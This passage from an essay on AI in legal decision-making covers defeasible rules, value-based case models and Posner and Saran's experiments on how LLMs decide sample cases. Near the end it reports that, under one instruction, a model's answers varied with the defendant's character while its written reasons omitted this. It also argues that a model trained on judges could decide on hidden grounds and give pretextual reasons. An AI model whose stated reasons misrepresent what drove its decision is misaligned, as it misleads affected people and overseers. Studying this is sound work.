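Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarizes a related argument by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira. He holds that a court has authority over the parties only if a human judge has written reasons for their case and can defend them. In his view, statistical systems can't supply such reasons because their outputs are correlations. That objection doesn't apply to the nationality program, which gives reasons specific to each case. But nobody has to defend those reasons when the program gives them, and a claimant who thinks a rule makes no sense in her situation has nobody to tell until she appeals.

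### Handing the question to a person

The simplest repair is to let a person make the judgments that the program can't. The nationality program's conditional answers and its questions to the user both do this, but they leave the judgment outside the stated reasons. An office can require the official to write down why he answered as he did, but, as with the official's letter, nothing ensures that the reasons he gives are what caused his answer.

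Referral also works only for terms that the designer has marked as vague. A program that refers cases about roller skates to a person will still forbid the memorial without referral, because "truck" is on its list of vehicles. It would also have passed Gregory's reorganization without referral, because the relevant terms would not have been marked as vague.

*Defeasible rules* deal with some of these cases. Such a rule holds unless something defeats it, so a program can withdraw a conclusion when it receives new facts. At the first international conference on AI and law, in 1987, according to Bench-Capon and colleagues, Thomas Gordon stressed that legislation needs rules of this kind because it is full of general provisions with exceptions. For the park, a programmer might write

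r₁: vehicle → forbidden

r₂: answering an emergency → permitted

r₂ > r₁

where the last line gives the second rule priority. An ambulance may enter, and the trace shows that r₁ applied and r₂ defeated it. Catala's exceptions work in a similar way. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor went further in the 1990s with a logic in which the priorities can themselves be conclusions of rules, such as the principle that a later statute overrides an earlier one. The reason for preferring one rule to another then appears in the trace too.

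But somebody has to have thought of the exception. The truck is still forbidden, because nobody wrote a rule about memorials. A programmer could add a general exception,

r₃: entry would not harm the purpose of the rule → permitted

and the program would then have to ask a person about the purpose for every vehicle. That would save the memorial. It would also turn the rule into the kind of advice that Schauer warned against, and the trace would contain only the person's yes or no.

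In 1988, Trevor Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed another way to represent open texture. Their program would hold rules that support opposite conclusions about the same term, and show the user the arguments on both sides. For Adler and her weekly carers, it might offer these:

- *She lives alone.* Nobody else has a home at her address, and she shares her bills and meals with no household member.
- *She does not live alone.* Another adult sleeps there every night and could notice if the heating failed.

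An official then chooses between the arguments. This is better than asking him a bare question, because it shows him an argument he might not have thought of, and an appeal body can see which one he rejected. But the record still doesn't show why he chose as he did. An official who disliked Adler's house could pick the second argument for that reason, and the record wouldn't show it. HYPO has the same limit. The official also won't see an argument unless the statute or a precedent suggested it to the people who wrote the rules.

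### Foxes, ducks and fish

A program can go further if it contains the purposes that explain why an argument matters. In 1993, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner criticized case-based programs for lacking these purposes. One such program, HYPO, could count and compare the similarities between two disputes, but it had no information about why a court should care about them. Berman and Hafner illustrated the problem with old cases in which somebody interfered with a person chasing a wild animal.

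Bench-Capon and Sartor later built a model around the same cases, in which each factor promotes a *value*, a purpose that the law serves. A simplified version looks like this:

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v. Post* (1805): the defendant killed a fox that the plaintiff was hunting | None | Plaintiff had not caught it | Defendant |
| *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707): the defendant scared ducks away from the plaintiff's pond | Earning a living; on his own land | Plaintiff had not caught them | Plaintiff |
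| *Young v. Hitchens* (1844): the defendant took fish from inside the plaintiff's closing net | Earning a living | Plaintiff had not caught them; defendant was earning a living too | Defendant |

Requiring a hunter to have caught the animal promotes certainty by reducing lawsuits about who was chasing what. Protecting people who earn a living encourages productive work, and protecting landowners makes property more secure.

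Suppose the court in *Young* had only the other two cases to go on. The *a fortiori* rule gives no answer. The fisherman can distinguish *Pierson*, because he was earning a living and the fox hunter was not. His rival can distinguish *Keeble*, because the fisherman did not own the sea. But the values settle it:

- finding for the plaintiff promotes {productive work}
- finding for the defendant promotes {certainty, productive work}

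The defendant's side promotes everything the plaintiff's side does, and also certainty, so the defendant should win. The program can print this comparison, which is the step that produced the verdict. The added judgment is part of the stated reasons, unlike the user's choice between two arguments.

Suppose the man who disturbed the net was a prankster rather than another fisherman. The court then has to weigh productive work against certainty, and the precedents don't settle which matters more. *Keeble* shows only that productive work and secure property together outweigh certainty. The fisherman wins under the theory that earning a living was enough by itself in that case, but may lose under the theory that owning the land was essential. Bench-Capon and Sartor treat deciding a case as choosing between such theories, and prefer one that explains more of the precedents with fewer special assumptions.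 Where that doesn't settle the case, somebody has to rank the values.

The printout would show the ranking, and the losing party could argue that the law should give more weight to certainty. It would not show why the designer ranked the values that way, or why he decided that the rule about catching animals serves certainty rather than, say, good sportsmanship. The designer makes these judgments at an earlier stage, but in a form that people can read and dispute before any case depends on them.

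A program that weighs values could also have rejected Gregory's scheme, if someone had recorded that the exemption exists to let businesses reorganize. It could not have helped Woodson, because a program can weigh only the factors on its list, and the Supreme Court wanted sentencing courts to consider factors that might not be listed.

### Would a more flexible machine judge differently?

A language model has no such list. It can read the whole file, including the blow to Woodson's face, and in principle give weight to anything. Posner and Saran tested whether a model would do so by repeating the war-crimes experiment in which sympathy for the defendant, but not precedent, had apparently swayed federal judges. They ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. It followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, like 91 law students in an earlier version of the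 experiment.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model less formalist. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should be too, it mentioned but dismissed the defendant's work for reconciliation. They also had it read Fuller's 1949 story in which five judges disagree about whether trapped cave explorers who killed and ate one of their party are guilty of murder. It predicted that two of the five would free the war-crimes defendant. But when it decided the case itself using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, it cited the realities of modern warfare to support the verdict it had given as a formalist.

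Sympathy affected the model's answers under only one instruction, which asked it to assess the trial court's judgment as a legal scholar. Its answers then varied with the defendant's character, although the reported direction is the opposite of the judges', and its written reasons did not mention his character. Judged by its effects, the instruction made the model more flexible but its stated reasons less faithful.

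Because the war-crimes case was unusual, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a second experiment, about a car accident. A passenger's pain and lost enjoyment of life were valued at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. Some of the 61 federal judges in the original experiment had to follow a rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. The others had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers intended this to mean the state where both people lived.

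The judges gave the answer that the designers counted as correct 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, under the rule and the standard alike. So did Gemini 3 Pro, while some less capable models did worse:

| Model | Followed the law, as the designers defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
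| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always followed the standard and never the rule. It apparently chose the state where the two people lived every time, regardless of what the law required.

The judges seem to have been avoiding the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, while the designers thought the law required it in 46 percent. The gap was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which fits the idea that a vague law gives a judge more room to do what she thinks is just. Posner and Saran add that most of the opinions, human and machine, don't mention how the cap would affect the victim's compensation.

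They also doubt that the standard had only one right answer. One judge who chose Kansas law listed the accident, the hospital treatment and the car rental, all in Kansas, and dismissed the driver and passenger's shared home state as trivial by comparison. If the standard allows that argument, he made no mistake. GPT-5 chose the shared home state in all 100 of its runs under the standard, so it may have been applying the standard as a rule, though lawyers had written it to let judges weigh the facts. Among the models tested on the car accident, the most capable were the most formalist, but each experiment used a single dispute, and newer models may behave differently.

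Many claimants would welcome this. A pensioner who meets every condition wants an official who applies them and doesn't care about her house. Posner and Saran see a problem in the comparison with students, because few people would want students as judges. They suspect that models have learned the "official story" of judging from the opinions in their training data, which give the legal grounds for a decision and leave out the judge's sympathy.

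Developers might still train a model to match what judges do. Posner and Saran point out that a model that fully succeeded would decide like a realist but write like a formalist, so its stated reasons would not explain how it had decided. A model trained on the files of Adler's second office could learn to refuse people with large houses and give a visiting grandson as the reason.
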